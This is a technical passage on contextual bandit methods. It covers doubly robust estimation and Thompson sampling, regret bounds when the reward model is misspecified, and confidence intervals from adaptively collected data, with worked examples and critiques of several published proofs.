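The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the product of the errors in the reward model and the propensity. If the model predicts 2.77 instead of 4 and the analyst uses a propensity of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the bias is −1.23 × 0.5, or −0.62. The model alone would have a bias of −1.23, and the weights alone −2. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) derive the same product for the value of a whole policy in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, including when the logs come from a learner whose propensities change over time.

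A bandit that stores its propensities has p̂ = p, so the bias is zero however bad the model is. But the same is true of plain weighting. Protection against a wrong model is therefore no special advantage of the doubly robust estimator in a bandit, and Kim and colleagues, who built a Thompson sampling algorithm on it, call this kind of robustness insignificant there. The remaining advantage is lower variance. With exact propensities, the variance per case is

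σ²/p + (f − μ)²(1 − p)/p,

so the squared error of the model replaces the squared reward. The first part stays the same even with a perfect model, which is why Wang and colleagues switch away from large weights altogether.

The table compares estimates of the arm's average reward at context 2, where the true value is 4. It assumes 300 cases and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The doubly robust rows treat the model as fixed in advance, and the regression rows treat the number of observations at each context as fixed.

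| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 4 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Weights clipped at 0.2 | 2 | 0.62 | 2.09 |
| Self-normalised weights | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Direct regression | 2.77 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Weighted regression | 3.67 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Doubly robust, with direct regression | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Doubly robust, with weighted regression | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
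| The same, clipped at 0.2 | 3.83 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Self-normalised weights do well here because context 2 occurs 100 times, so the estimate is the average of the observed rewards. This option is unavailable when contexts seldom repeat. In the last row, clipping biases the estimate much less when combined with a good model, because it removes half of the correction to the model rather than half of the reward. Dudík and colleagues likewise note that slightly inflated propensities can be useful even if the analyst knows the true ones. The difficulty is that the model's accuracy is unknown in contexts where the learner has little data.

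Dudík and colleagues ran experiments on nine classification datasets, using logs in which every arm had the same propensity. The doubly robust estimator had a lower error than plain weighting, while a linear reward model alone was clearly biased. Policies trained on the doubly robust estimates were also better on all nine datasets. In "A Contextual Bandit Bake-off", however, weighted regression did better than doubly robust estimation.

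For a linear regression, weighting and the doubly robust method can give the same line. Suppose the learner assigns each case its doubly robust value, f + (z/p)(r − f), and fits a new line to all cases. If f is the weighted fit and there is no ridge penalty, the new line is the same as the old one, because the predictions f already lie on that line and the equation that defines the weighted fit makes the corrections, multiplied by the features, add up to zero. With a different f, the new line still approaches the best linear approximation as long as overlap holds. A bandit that fits a line to doubly robust values therefore still ends up predicting 3.67 at context 2.

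### Doubly robust Thompson sampling

Doubly robust Thompson sampling (DRTS), the algorithm by Kim and colleagues, uses such values in its regression. In their setting, each arm i has its own feature vector xᵢ in every round, and all arms share one coefficient vector β. The substitute reward that every arm receives after each round, which they call a pseudo-reward, is

xᵢᵀβ̌ + (zᵢ/πᵢ)( Y − xᵢᵀβ̌ ),

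where β̌ is a preliminary estimate of β, zᵢ is 1 for the chosen arm and 0 for the others, πᵢ is the arm's propensity and Y is the observed reward. With 20 arms, each round adds 20 rows to the regression, whereas LinTS and BLTS would add one.

DRTS keeps small propensities out of this formula by drawing again if the winning arm's probability of winning is not above a threshold γ. With K arms, γ lies between 1/(K + 1) and 1/K, so at least one arm's probability always exceeds it. The algorithm stops after a maximum number of attempts, set high enough that failure is very unlikely.

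Suppose three arms win the draw with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and γ is 0.3. After resampling, the first two arms have propensities of about 63% and 37%, and the third has a propensity close to zero. The algorithm uses these new propensities in the pseudo-rewards, so the weight of a chosen arm almost never exceeds 1/γ.

Clipping would bias the pseudo-rewards and leave the choice of arm unchanged, but the proof by Kim and colleagues depends on changing that choice. The proof defines a set of arms whose regret is small, given the current error in the coefficients and the remaining uncertainty, and shows that the arms outside this set have a total probability of at most γ of being drawn. Any arm with a probability above γ must therefore belong to the set, and resampling makes the learner choose such an arm almost every time.

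The drawback of resampling is that it nearly eliminates exploration of unpromising arms. If one of three arms comes out best in 95% of the draws, DRTS almost always plays it. The pseudo-rewards of the other arms are then just the model's predictions, which the learner adds to its data as if they were evidence. Pulls of the favoured arm can still provide information about the others if the arms share coefficients and the model is correct, but if the model is wrong, nothing corrects its predictions for arms that the learner has stopped playing.

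The regret bound is of order √T/φ², where φ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the average covariance matrix of all arms' features. φ² measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. If the features are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, 1/φ² is d + 2 and the bound is of order d√T, which is smaller than the known bound for LinTS by a factor of √d. If the features are strongly correlated, φ² is close to zero and the bound can be worse than the one for LinTS.

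The proof does not fully cover the arms below the threshold. It requires the errors in the pseudo-rewards to cancel out over time. For such an arm, they would cancel only if an extremely unlikely pull occurred and received an enormous weight, so in practice the same prediction error recurs round after round. The proof replaces the errors with a sequence that is bounded, averages zero and almost always equals them, but no such sequence exists if the error is the same in nearly every round. The recurring error fades if β̌ approaches the true coefficients, but the proof assumes only that the error of β̌ stays bounded.

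Kim and colleagues compared DRTS with LinTS and BLTS in simulations with 10 or 20 arms and 20 or 30 features, averaging the results over 10 runs of 20,000 rounds each. DRTS had lower regret and a more stable estimate of the coefficients, and its advantage in estimation was clearest with 30 features. It did better even though they tried only four combinations of settings for it and twelve for BLTS. The ridge penalty may explain part of the advantage, because it grew with the square root of the number of rounds in DRTS but stayed at 1 in the other two algorithms. The rewards were linear, so the weights in BLTS had no lasting bias to correct, and the simulations did not test misspecified models.

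### Later algorithms

*Doubly-Robust Lasso Bandit* (2019), a forerunner of DRTS for problems with many irrelevant features, combines pseudo-rewards with the LASSO. Its regret bound does not depend on the number of arms and grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

Two later algorithms lower the regret bound further. *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Paik, 2022) extends DRTS to rewards such as clicks, whose probability follows a known curve, such as a logistic one, instead of a straight line. The algorithm fits the preliminary estimate to pseudo-rewards too, and recalculates all earlier pseudo-rewards whenever that estimate changes. The resampling rule stays the same. For well-spread contexts, the regret is of order √(dT/κ), up to logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve. If click probabilities can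 be as low as 1%, the slope of a logistic curve there is about 0.01, which makes the bound ten times larger than with a slope of 1. The analyst still has to choose the right curve and features.

The algorithm in *Squeeze All* (Kim, Paik and Oh, 2022) chooses at random whether its estimator uses the contexts of all arms or only that of the chosen arm. Its regret bound is of order √(dT log T), and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better than √(dT) in this setting.

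Kim (2025), in *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Thompson Sampling*, points out that adding a pseudo-reward for every arm also creates variance, which grows with the number of arms, and that earlier methods controlled this variance by restricting the contexts. Kim's algorithm replaces the contexts of the unchosen arms with at most d artificial ones, where d is the number of features. The artificial contexts are perpendicular to each other and preserve the sum of xxᵀ over the contexts x. With 1,000 arms and 10 features, each round then adds at most 11 rows to the regression instead of 1,000.

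Rewards for artificial contexts are never observed, so the algorithm draws one context at random from the artificial ones and the chosen arm's real one, picking the real one with a fixed probability γ. If it draws an artificial context, it repeats both the choice of arm and the draw. Once it draws the real context, it plays the arm and weights its prediction error by 1/γ. The paper states a regret bound of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of contexts.

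The proof of this bound has a serious gap. A weight of 1/γ would be right if the real context counted only in a share γ of rounds, but after the repeated draws it counts in practically all of them. The artificial contexts therefore always receive the model's own predictions. If every round succeeds, the paper's formulas reduce to

θ̂ = θ̌ + V⁻¹θ̌,

where θ̌ is the ordinary ridge estimate from the chosen arms and V is the matrix that includes all the contexts. As V grows, the new estimate becomes almost identical to the old one. The proof misses this because it treats success after repeated draws as if it were success on the first draw in every round. With γ = 0.5, the probability of first-draw success in 20 rounds in a row is below one in a million.

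For example, suppose two arms have fixed features (1, 0) and (0, 1). As long as the learner plays only the first arm, its estimate for the second stays at zero. But V includes the second arm's context in every round, so the random draws for that arm become narrower, as if the learner had observed its rewards. The learner can then stay with the first arm even if the second is better.

In Kim's simulations, the algorithm nevertheless had lower regret than LinTS, LinUCB, DRTS and two other methods in every setting. The simulations used 20 or 30 arms and 10 or 30 features, and Kim averaged the results over 20 runs. In half of the rounds, half of the features were set to zero at random. Narrower draws may partly explain the result, since less exploration often lowers regret when the rewards are linear and the contexts keep changing.

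## How much regret is unavoidable when the reward model is wrong?

When the reward model is wrong, regret can grow in proportion to the number of cases, and on some problems no bandit that chooses arms through that model can prevent it. The guarantees for balanced and doubly robust Thompson sampling leave out this loss because they assume realizability. Other researchers have derived bounds that include it and algorithms that keep it close to the minimum. Part of the loss comes from the learner's own skewed data, which weighting can correct, and the rest comes from the limits of the model.

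### Measuring how wrong a model is

The strictest measure is the worst-case error ε that Amortila and colleagues use, here the smallest number for which some model f stays within ε of the true expected reward μ at every context x and arm a. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, use an average over the contexts that arrive:

min_f √( (1/T) Σₜ maxₐ ( f(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, a) )² ).

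Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, also average over arms. For each assignment rule that depends on the context only through some model in the class, they take the mean squared error of the best model under that rule. B is the largest of these errors, and their average misspecification is √B.

One of their examples shows how far worst-case and average misspecification can differ. The context x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has an expected reward of 0 for x up to 0.5 and 1 above that, and arm 2 always has 0.5. A straight line cannot stay closer than 0.5 to a jump of height 1, so the worst-case ε is 0.5. The best linear approximation for arm 1 is 1.5x − 0.25, with a root mean squared error of 0.25, so both average measures are 0.25. This line crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so a learner that used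 it would pick the better arm in every context, even though its reward model is badly wrong.

### A loss that never shrinks

In a linear contextual bandit, each arm has d features and all arms share one coefficient vector. With a model misspecified by ε, the best possible worst-case regret is of the order of

d√T + ε√d · T,

up to logarithms. The first term is the usual cost of learning a correct model, and the second is the price of misspecification. The second overtakes the first after about d/ε² cases. With 25 features and ε = 0.01, and with all constants set to 1, the terms are:

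| Cases | d√T | ε√d · T | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 250,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 0.10 |
| 25,000,000 | 125,000 | 1,250,000 | 0.055 |

A small error is therefore hard to notice in a short experiment. In a long one, the loss per case approaches 0.05, which is five times the model's error.

### Where the factor √d comes from

The factor √d arises because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) builds on an argument by Du and colleagues. Suppose one arm has reward δ and all the others have reward 0. Each arm i has a feature vector xᵢ of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors is at most ε/δ in absolute value. If arm i is the good one, the coefficient vector δxᵢ predicts its reward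 exactly and is off by at most ε on every other arm. This holds whichever arm is good, so knowing that the rewards are almost linear does not help the learner find it, and on average it has to try about half of the arms.

The number of arms that fit into the space grows exponentially with d(ε/δ)². Finding an arm within δ of the best can therefore take at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

pulls, even without noise. With 801 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 36 billion pulls for δ = 0.02. For δ = ε√d, which is 0.28 here, the formula gives less than one pull, so the obstacle has disappeared.

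Lattimore and colleagues also show that a learner can reach an accuracy of this order cheaply. It pulls a small set of arms in proportions ρ(a) and fits a line by least squares. Let G = Σ ρ(a)xₐxₐᵀ. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees proportions for which x_bᵀG⁻¹x_b ≤ d for every arm b. If Δₐ is the model's error on arm a, the resulting error in the prediction for arm b is at most

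Σ ρ(a) |Δₐ| |x_bᵀG⁻¹xₐ| ≤ ε Σ ρ(a) |x_bᵀG⁻¹xₐ| ≤ ε √(x_bᵀG⁻¹x_b) ≤ ε√d.

The second inequality holds because an average never exceeds the corresponding root mean square. The bound is tight only if the errors on the sampled arms all shift the prediction for arm b in the same direction.

Ordinary prediction avoids the factor. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error is on the order of d/n + ε², where n is the number of observations. But a bandit picks the arm with the highest prediction, which may be the one where the errors add up.

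### How FALCON+ undoes its own success

FALCON+, an algorithm that Simchi-Levi and Xu designed for well-specified models, works in periods called epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, it fits a reward model to the data from the previous one. It then gives every arm except the one with the highest prediction the propensity

1 / ( K + γ · gap ),

where K is the number of arms, "gap" is how far the arm's prediction falls short of the highest, and γ grows from epoch to epoch. The favoured arm gets the remaining probability.

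Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it with linear models on the example with the jump. In 50 simulations, average regret fell at first and later rose again, while individual runs swung between very good and very bad epochs.

A calculation without noise shows the cycle. Suppose an epoch starts with the best linear approximation and γ = 100. The learner picks the right arm almost everywhere, and at x = 0.25 it chooses arm 1 with a probability of 2.5%. About 95% of arm 1's observations therefore come from contexts above 0.5, where its reward is 1. The line fitted to these data is 0.465 + 0.659x, which predicts a higher reward for arm 1 than for arm 2 at every x above about 0.05. In the next epoch, the learner picks the wrong arm in about 45% of rounds and loses an average of about 0.22 per round. Those mistakes give arm 1 observations from nearly all contexts, so the next fit is again close to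 the best linear approximation, 1.5x − 0.25.

When Thompson sampling uses two wrong models, its beliefs fluctuate for a similar reason, but in that case neither model fits both arms. Here the class contains a line that leads to perfect choices, and the learner repeatedly reaches that line and then moves away from it.

LinUCB, which keeps all its data, can approach the best linear approximation and then move away from it permanently. In *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2021), Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey ran it on the same example with less noise. Its model was close to the best linear approximation after a few hundred observations but then drifted away, and the average regret per case over 100 simulations increased. They also construct examples with an arbitrarily small average error in which LinUCB's confidence intervals, given data from the optimal policy, converge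 on a bad policy.

### Holding the fit in place

Their first remedy, Epsilon-FALCON, assigns arms uniformly at random in a share η of each epoch's cases. It keeps only models whose squared error on these uniform cases is close to the minimum, then picks the one that best fits the rest of the epoch's data. As the uniform data accumulate, the set of permitted models shrinks around the best approximation under uniform assignment. When each arm has its own linear model, exact inverse propensity weights would produce the same approximation. The method thus has the same target as balancing but reaches it without large weights.

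For linear models with d parameters in total, the regret is at most of the order of

√(KTd) + KT √(b/√η) + ηT,

up to logarithms, where b is the mean squared error of that best approximation. The analyst has to choose η. The best choice depends on b, which is usually unknown, and reduces the last two terms to the order of K^(4/5) b^(2/5) T.

This guarantee can greatly overstate the loss. In the example with the jump, b is 1/32, and with constants of 1 the formula gives a loss of 0.44 per case, although always choosing arm 2 would lose only 0.25. Once the fit has converged, the learner makes mistakes only in the cases it assigns uniformly at random, so with η = 5% it would lose about 0.0125 per case in the long run.

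### Falling back on a policy that worked

Safe-FALCON, the later remedy, monitors the rewards instead of changing the regression. After each epoch, it computes a lower confidence limit for the average reward of the assignment rule it has just used, and stores the highest limit so far. During later epochs, it regularly compares its total reward with the total implied by that limit, minus an allowance for the regret expected under a correct model. If its total reward is too low, it returns to the rule with the highest limit and uses that rule from then on.

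The proof rests on the observation that misspecification does no visible harm at first. While the error from limited data is larger than the error of the model class, regret falls as fast as with a correct model. By the time the two are equal, the learner has used a rule whose regret per case is of the order of √(KB). Later rules may be worse, but then either the test detects the shortfall or the shortfall is small enough for the bound to hold. For linear models, the total regret is at most of the order of

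√(KB) · T + √(KTd),

up to logarithms, and the learner does not need to know B.

In simulations with the jump, a version with one additional test detected the problem some time after epoch 12, which starts at about case 4,000. From then on, regret per case stayed constant in each run, but the learner stopped learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest future work on algorithms that keep experimenting after the switch.

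### What no regression-based bandit can avoid

They also prove that no algorithm in a large family can improve on the order of the √(KB) · T term. For any K ≥ 2 and any B up to 1/(2K), they construct a problem and a model class in which every assignment rule based on the class has regret of at least the order of √(KB) per case. The family includes rules that depend on the context only through a model in the class, and random mixtures of such rules. Greedy algorithms, FALCON+ and Thompson sampling belong to this family. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms belong only informally, because they become almost greedy in the long run.

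To see why, suppose there are ten arms, and in each context one of them pays 0.2 and the others nothing. Each arm is the good one equally often, but which arm is good depends on a feature that the model leaves out. The best available model predicts 0.02 for every arm. Its root mean squared error is only 0.06, because its predictions are nearly right for the nine arms that pay nothing, but the large error always falls on the arm that the learner should choose. The learner can only guess, so it loses 0.18 per case on average, close to √(KB), which is 0.19.

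BLTS also belongs to this family. Its weights affect which function it draws from the model class but do not change the class itself, so the loss in this example is still 0.18 even when every inverse propensity weight is exact.

### Coping with an unknown error

An algorithm that knew ε could explore more when ε was large. Lattimore and colleagues describe a version of LinUCB that does this for changing contexts, but they leave open whether a learner could do as well without knowing ε. This is difficult because ε depends on the true reward function, so the learner cannot simply estimate it from the data.

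Foster and colleagues solved the problem by running about log T copies of one algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of ε. A master algorithm divides the cases between the copies and learns which of them does best. For linear contextual bandits, the regret is at most of the order of

d√T log T + ε√d · T,

where ε is now the average misspecification. The contexts may follow any sequence fixed in advance, but the regression method has to predict well as each case arrives. Safe-FALCON needs no copies and works with ordinary regression on batches of data, but its proof requires independent contexts from one distribution.

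Another option is to make the model more flexible as data accumulate. Suppose there are two arms, and the analyst can use either a model with 5 parameters and B = 0.0001 or a correct model with 500 parameters. With constants of 1, the regret bounds per case are √(10/T) + 0.014 for the simple model and √(1,000/T) for the correct one. The simple model's bound is lower until T reaches about four million cases.

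*Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021) gives an algorithm that makes such changes automatically. It uses standard model selection for regression, which favours simple models when data are scarce, and adjusts the amount of exploration to the models in use. If at least one candidate class is well specified, the linear term disappears after enough cases, and the regret is then of order √(KdT) up to logarithms, where d is the complexity of the simplest correct class.

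### Searching for a policy instead of a reward model

Some algorithms have regret of order √T without any assumption about the rewards, which seems to contradict the lower bound. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such algorithm, which Dimakopoulou and colleagues used as a baseline under the name ILTCB. The analyst specifies a set Π of policies, each mapping every context to an arm. The learner estimates each policy's average reward by inverse propensity weighting, which needs no reward model. It draws policies at random, favouring those with high estimates, and gives every arm a minimum probability that shrinks over time. It also spreads its choices so that it estimates promising policies more precisely than bad ones.

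The regret is at most of the order of √(KT log(T|Π|/δ)), plus a smaller term, with probability at least 1 − δ. An older algorithm, Exp4, reaches √(KT log|Π|), which Slivkins describes as essentially the best possible. With ten arms, a million policies and a million cases, Exp4's bound is about 12,000, or 0.012 per case. However, Exp4 updates a weight for every policy, so it is too slow for large sets of policies. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm instead calls a classification solver, which looks for the policy with the highest total reward on a list of examples. Solving that problem exactly is often infeasible, so practical versions use approximations.

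The apparent contradiction comes from two definitions of regret. Here the comparison is with the best policy in Π, not with the best arm in each context. The two are related by

regret against the best arm = regret against the best policy in Π + T · gap,

where the gap is the difference in average reward between always choosing the best arm and following the best policy in Π. In the example with ten arms, let Π contain the policies that ignore the missing feature. All of them earn 0.02 per case, so the learner has no expected regret against the best of them. It still loses 0.18 per case against the best arm.

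Policy search can nevertheless do much better than regression because of the first term of this sum. In the example with the jump, the policy "arm 1 above 0.5, arm 2 below" is optimal. If Π contains it, the gap is zero and the regret is of order √T even against the best arm, although every linear reward model is wrong. The simulation with misleading starting data is an intermediate case. The best linear approximations lose 0.18 per case, of which a search over single cut-offs on the sum of the features could recover only 0.03, and recovering the rest requires a richer set of policies.

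The choice of Π therefore determines what low regret means. In *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2026) choose Π for a system that sends each search query to one of several models. Comparing the system with the best single model ignores differences between queries, and comparing it with every possible routing rule makes the problem intractable. They compare it with rules based on quadratic scores, which match the approximate form of the rewards in their setting.

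Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, show that regret against the best policy in a class can grow far more slowly than √T, and in the most favourable case only like (log T)². Their algorithm scores each policy by inverse propensity weighting with clipped weights, adds a penalty for uncertainty, and follows the policy with the best result. The clipping threshold rises over time so that the bias from clipping shrinks. The main condition is that any policy nearly as good as the best one must also choose arms with similar probabilities.

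One of their examples has a single context and two arms, and every policy must give each arm at least a probability c. If c is 5% and the arms' expected rewards differ by 0.2, the best permitted policy loses 0.01 per case compared with always choosing the better arm, or 10,000 over a million cases. Regret against the best permitted policy would be only on the order of 190.

These results assume that rewards at a given context follow a fixed distribution. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives an efficient policy-search algorithm for losses that an adversary chooses, if the learner can sample from the context distribution and has an exact solver for the policy class.

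### Fewer model fits and dependent contexts

Recent work extends the regression-based bounds to more settings, but the linear term remains. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) generalises FALCON to large sets of arms. Its algorithm fits a reward model about log T times, or about log log T times if T is known in advance. For a million cases, that is roughly 20 fits, or 5 with T known. In each context, the algorithm chooses propensities that favour arms with high predictions but still cover the others well enough to evaluate them. With suitable parameters, the misspecification bound of Krishnamurthy and colleagues carries over to problems in which rewards are approximately linear in the features of many arms.

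Qin and Zhang also allow the distribution of contexts to change over time, but only when the reward model is correct. If no context is ever more than A times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution, the regret bound grows by a factor of A^(3/2), which is about 2.8 for A = 2.

Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, study contexts that depend on the previous context but not on the learner's choices. They turn the problem into a bandit without contexts. Each coefficient vector θ defines a rule that picks the arm with the highest prediction. The features of the arms it would pick, averaged over contexts, become one artificial arm. The learner waits before using each reward, so the context in each round is almost independent of the data used to make that round's choice.

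With misspecification ε, the regret is at most of the order of d√(T log T) + ε√d · T log T with high probability, the same bound that earlier work had shown for independent contexts. This bound treats the rate at which the influence of past contexts fades as fixed. If the influence of the starting context shrinks by a factor of β with each case and the learner does not know the long-run distribution, the first term grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − β).

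They tested the method on recordings from acoustic sensors that tracked a vehicle. For these data β was about 0.8, so this factor is 2.2. In one test, the rewards came from a function of the sensors' distances to the vehicle, and the linear model only approximated that function. The new algorithms had higher regret than LinUCB at first and lower regret later.

### Which bounds could balancing change?

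Balancing can prevent FALCON+'s additional losses. In the example with the jump, exact inverse propensity weights would bring the fit back to 1.5x − 0.25 in every epoch, so the cycle would not start. The largest weight in the epoch with γ = 100 is 77. FALCON+ increases γ roughly with the square root of the epoch's length, so the weights grow slowly enough for the noise in the fit to shrink.

A short calculation, not a published theorem, shows what this would achieve in general. Suppose each arm's fit has converged to its best approximation over the whole population, and let eₐ(x) be the remaining error for arm a. If the learner picks arm â although arm a* is better, arm â has at least as high a prediction, so the loss is at most

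|e_a*(x)| + |e_â(x)| ≤ √( 2 Σₐ eₐ(x)² ).

Averaged over contexts, the loss is at most √(2Kb), where b is again the mean squared error under uniform assignment. Since b is never larger than B, this upper bound matches the lower bound of order √(KB) up to a constant. A small unweighted error on the learner's own data does not guarantee this, because the model can have large errors for an arm in contexts where the learner seldom chooses it.

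The calculation requires exact propensities, independent contexts from a fixed distribution, and enough exploration to keep the weighted fit stable. BLTS does not ensure enough exploration, because its propensities can approach zero and it clips the weights.

The lower bounds hold even with ideal weights. Weighting cannot supply the missing feature in the example with ten arms, or identify the one good arm among billions with nearly perpendicular features. It also doesn't help against an arbitrary sequence of contexts, which the bound by Foster and colleagues allows, because a weighted fit converges to the best approximation for a population, and such a sequence need not come from one.

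## Can the collected data support valid conclusions afterwards?

Bandit data can support valid confidence intervals if the learner stored its propensities (the probabilities with which it chose each action), kept them above a floor, and used an assignment rule that stabilised over time. If the rule did not stabilise, the analyst needs further corrections and stronger assumptions. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Experimenters often want such intervals as well as good choices. For example, the designers of a health app may need to know how much a reminder helps and for whom.

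### Why the usual interval fails

In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues describe a trial with two equally good arms and no contexts. Rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half, each arm has a 50% chance of being assigned. The arm with the higher average reward then gets 90% of the assignments in the second half.

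Early bad luck lasts longer than good luck, because the arm that is behind gets few later observations. An arm's plain average is therefore too low on average. The table works out the errors for one arm in a trial with 10,000 cases, in thousandths:

| Estimate | Average error | Typical error if the arm was ahead at half-time | Typical error if it was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.7 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
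| Inverse propensity weights | 0 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Variance-stabilising weights | −1.5 | 12.1 | 19.5 |

Inverse propensity weights remove the average error. But second-half observations have a weight of 1.11 if the arm was ahead and 10 if it was behind, so the noise in the estimate depends on chance results in the first half. Over many trials, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, not a normal one. An interval of fixed width, based on the average variance, would miss the true value in 12% of trials in which the arm was behind and in 0.2% of the others. A longer trial has the same problem, because all the errors in the table shrink at the same rate.

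The last row of the table uses a remedy from the same paper. The analyst weights each case by 1/√p instead of the usual inverse propensity weight 1/p, where p is the propensity, and divides the weighted total by the sum of √p over all cases. Every case then adds the same variance to the total, regardless of the earlier data. The estimate keeps a small bias, but the ratio of its error to its standard error is normally distributed, and the validity of a confidence interval depends on that ratio.

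Hadad and colleagues apply the idea to doubly robust terms. They allow an arm's propensity to shrink, as long as it stays above a multiple of t^(−α) for some α below 1, and they require either the reward estimate to converge to the truth or the propensity to converge. In simulations with three arms and 100,000 cases, their intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for a poor arm with only about 50 observations. The coverage of ordinary intervals around the plain average was much too low when the arms were equal or nearly equal. They also warn that using estimated propensities for deterministic algorithms, as Dimakopoulou and colleagues proposed, does not guarantee normally distributed estimates.

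In *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, Bibaut, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to data with contexts. They estimate a policy's average reward and divide each doubly robust term by an estimate of its standard deviation given the history. Their theory allows exploration to decrease over time but not to stop. Zhan and colleagues developed a similar method in the same year. Both methods give confidence intervals for average rewards, not for regression coefficients.

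### Why a misspecified regression needs exact weights

The square-root weights do not give valid intervals when the regression is misspecified. In the three-context example, they give a prediction of 3.28 at context 2, while the best linear approximation gives 3.67. With more data, an interval would narrow around 3.28 rather than 3.67.

Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2025) explain in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* that an analyst can choose weights to control the noise when the model is well specified, because any weights lead to the true coefficients. If the model is misspecified, weights that change the mix of contexts and arms also change the coefficients that the fit approaches.

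They therefore require the analyst to name an evaluation policy, a fixed rule for assigning arms that defines this mix. Suppose the arms are doses a, the expected reward is 6a², and the analyst fits one straight line to all doses. If the evaluation policy spreads the doses evenly over 0, 0.1, ..., 0.5, the best line has a slope of 3. If it spreads them evenly over 0.6, 0.7, ..., 1, the slope is 9.6. (The paper's figure gives 4 and 15, which do not follow from its set-up.) Neither slope is more correct, so an interval for "the slope" has no meaning until the analyst names the policy.

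### The weighted estimating equation

Yongyi Guo and Ziping Xu fit a separate model to each arm in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025). They define the quantity of interest, θ*, as the solution of E[g(x, r; θ)] = 0, where r is the arm's reward and the average is over all contexts. The analyst chooses the function g to suit the question:

- For the best linear approximation, g is x(r − xᵀθ).
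- If the contexts contain measurement error with a known covariance matrix Σₑ, g is xr − (xxᵀ − Σₑ)θ. The solution gives the coefficients for the true, unobserved contexts.
- For an arm's contribution to the value of a policy π, g is π(a|x)r − θ.

The estimate θ̂ solves the weighted version

(1/T) Σₜ (zₜ / pₜ(xₜ)) g(xₜ, rₜ; θ) = 0,

where zₜ is 1 if the learner chose the arm and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is its exact propensity. The weights make the estimate consistent. A normal distribution requires more, because the variance of each term depends on 1/pₜ, which changes as the learner learns.

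Their extra condition is policy convergence. At any context, the propensity must approach a fixed value p̄(x) that is the same in every repetition of the experiment. The 2025 version also requires a constant floor under all propensities. If both conditions hold, along with independent contexts from one distribution and some technical assumptions, the error θ̂ − θ* is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√T. For the best linear approximation, its covariance matrix is

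(1/T) · E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ · E[ (r − xᵀθ*)² xxᵀ / p̄(x) ] · E[xxᵀ]⁻¹.

The squared residual includes both noise and the misfit of the line, so the formula does not require a correct model. The analyst can estimate each part from the data without knowing p̄.

In the three-context example with 3,000 cases and noise of standard deviation 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.089 for the prediction at context 2. A typical 95% interval runs from 3.49 to 3.84. This interval is valid for the best line's prediction of 3.67, but it excludes the arm's true average reward at context 2, which is 4. A reader who took it as an interval for that reward would be misled, even if its coverage of the line's prediction were good.

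### LinUCB can settle in two different places

Guo and Xu show with a simple example that policy convergence can fail. The context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. In both contexts, the expected reward is 1/2 for arm 0 and 1/12 for arm 1, and the observed rewards include normal noise. The learner models reward as a slope times x, with no intercept, although the true expected rewards don't depend on x. It uses LinUCB with a floor of 1% on each arm's probability, so it chooses the favoured arm with probability 99%.

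Across 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, this learner's final slope estimates for arm 1 fell into two separate groups, and so did its propensities at context −4. The inverse-propensity-weighted estimates were clearly not normally distributed, even though no weight exceeded 100. When the learner instead chose between the arms with equal probability, each quantity formed a single group and the weighted estimates were normally distributed.

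The two groups come from a feedback loop. If an arm always pays c, and the learner has chosen it m times at context −4 and n times at context 1, its fitted slope is

c (n − 4m) / (n + 16m).

This is close to c if most of the choices were at context 1 and close to −c/4 if most were at −4. LinUCB favours the arm with the larger slope at context 1 and the one with the smaller slope at −4. An arm chosen mainly at context 1 therefore gets a positive slope, which leads the learner to keep choosing it there. Ignoring noise, there are two stable outcomes:

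| | First outcome | Second outcome | Best linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of arm 0 | 0.413 | −0.125 | −0.088 |
| Slope of arm 1 | −0.021 | 0.069 | −0.015 |
| Favoured arm at context 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Favoured arm at context −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

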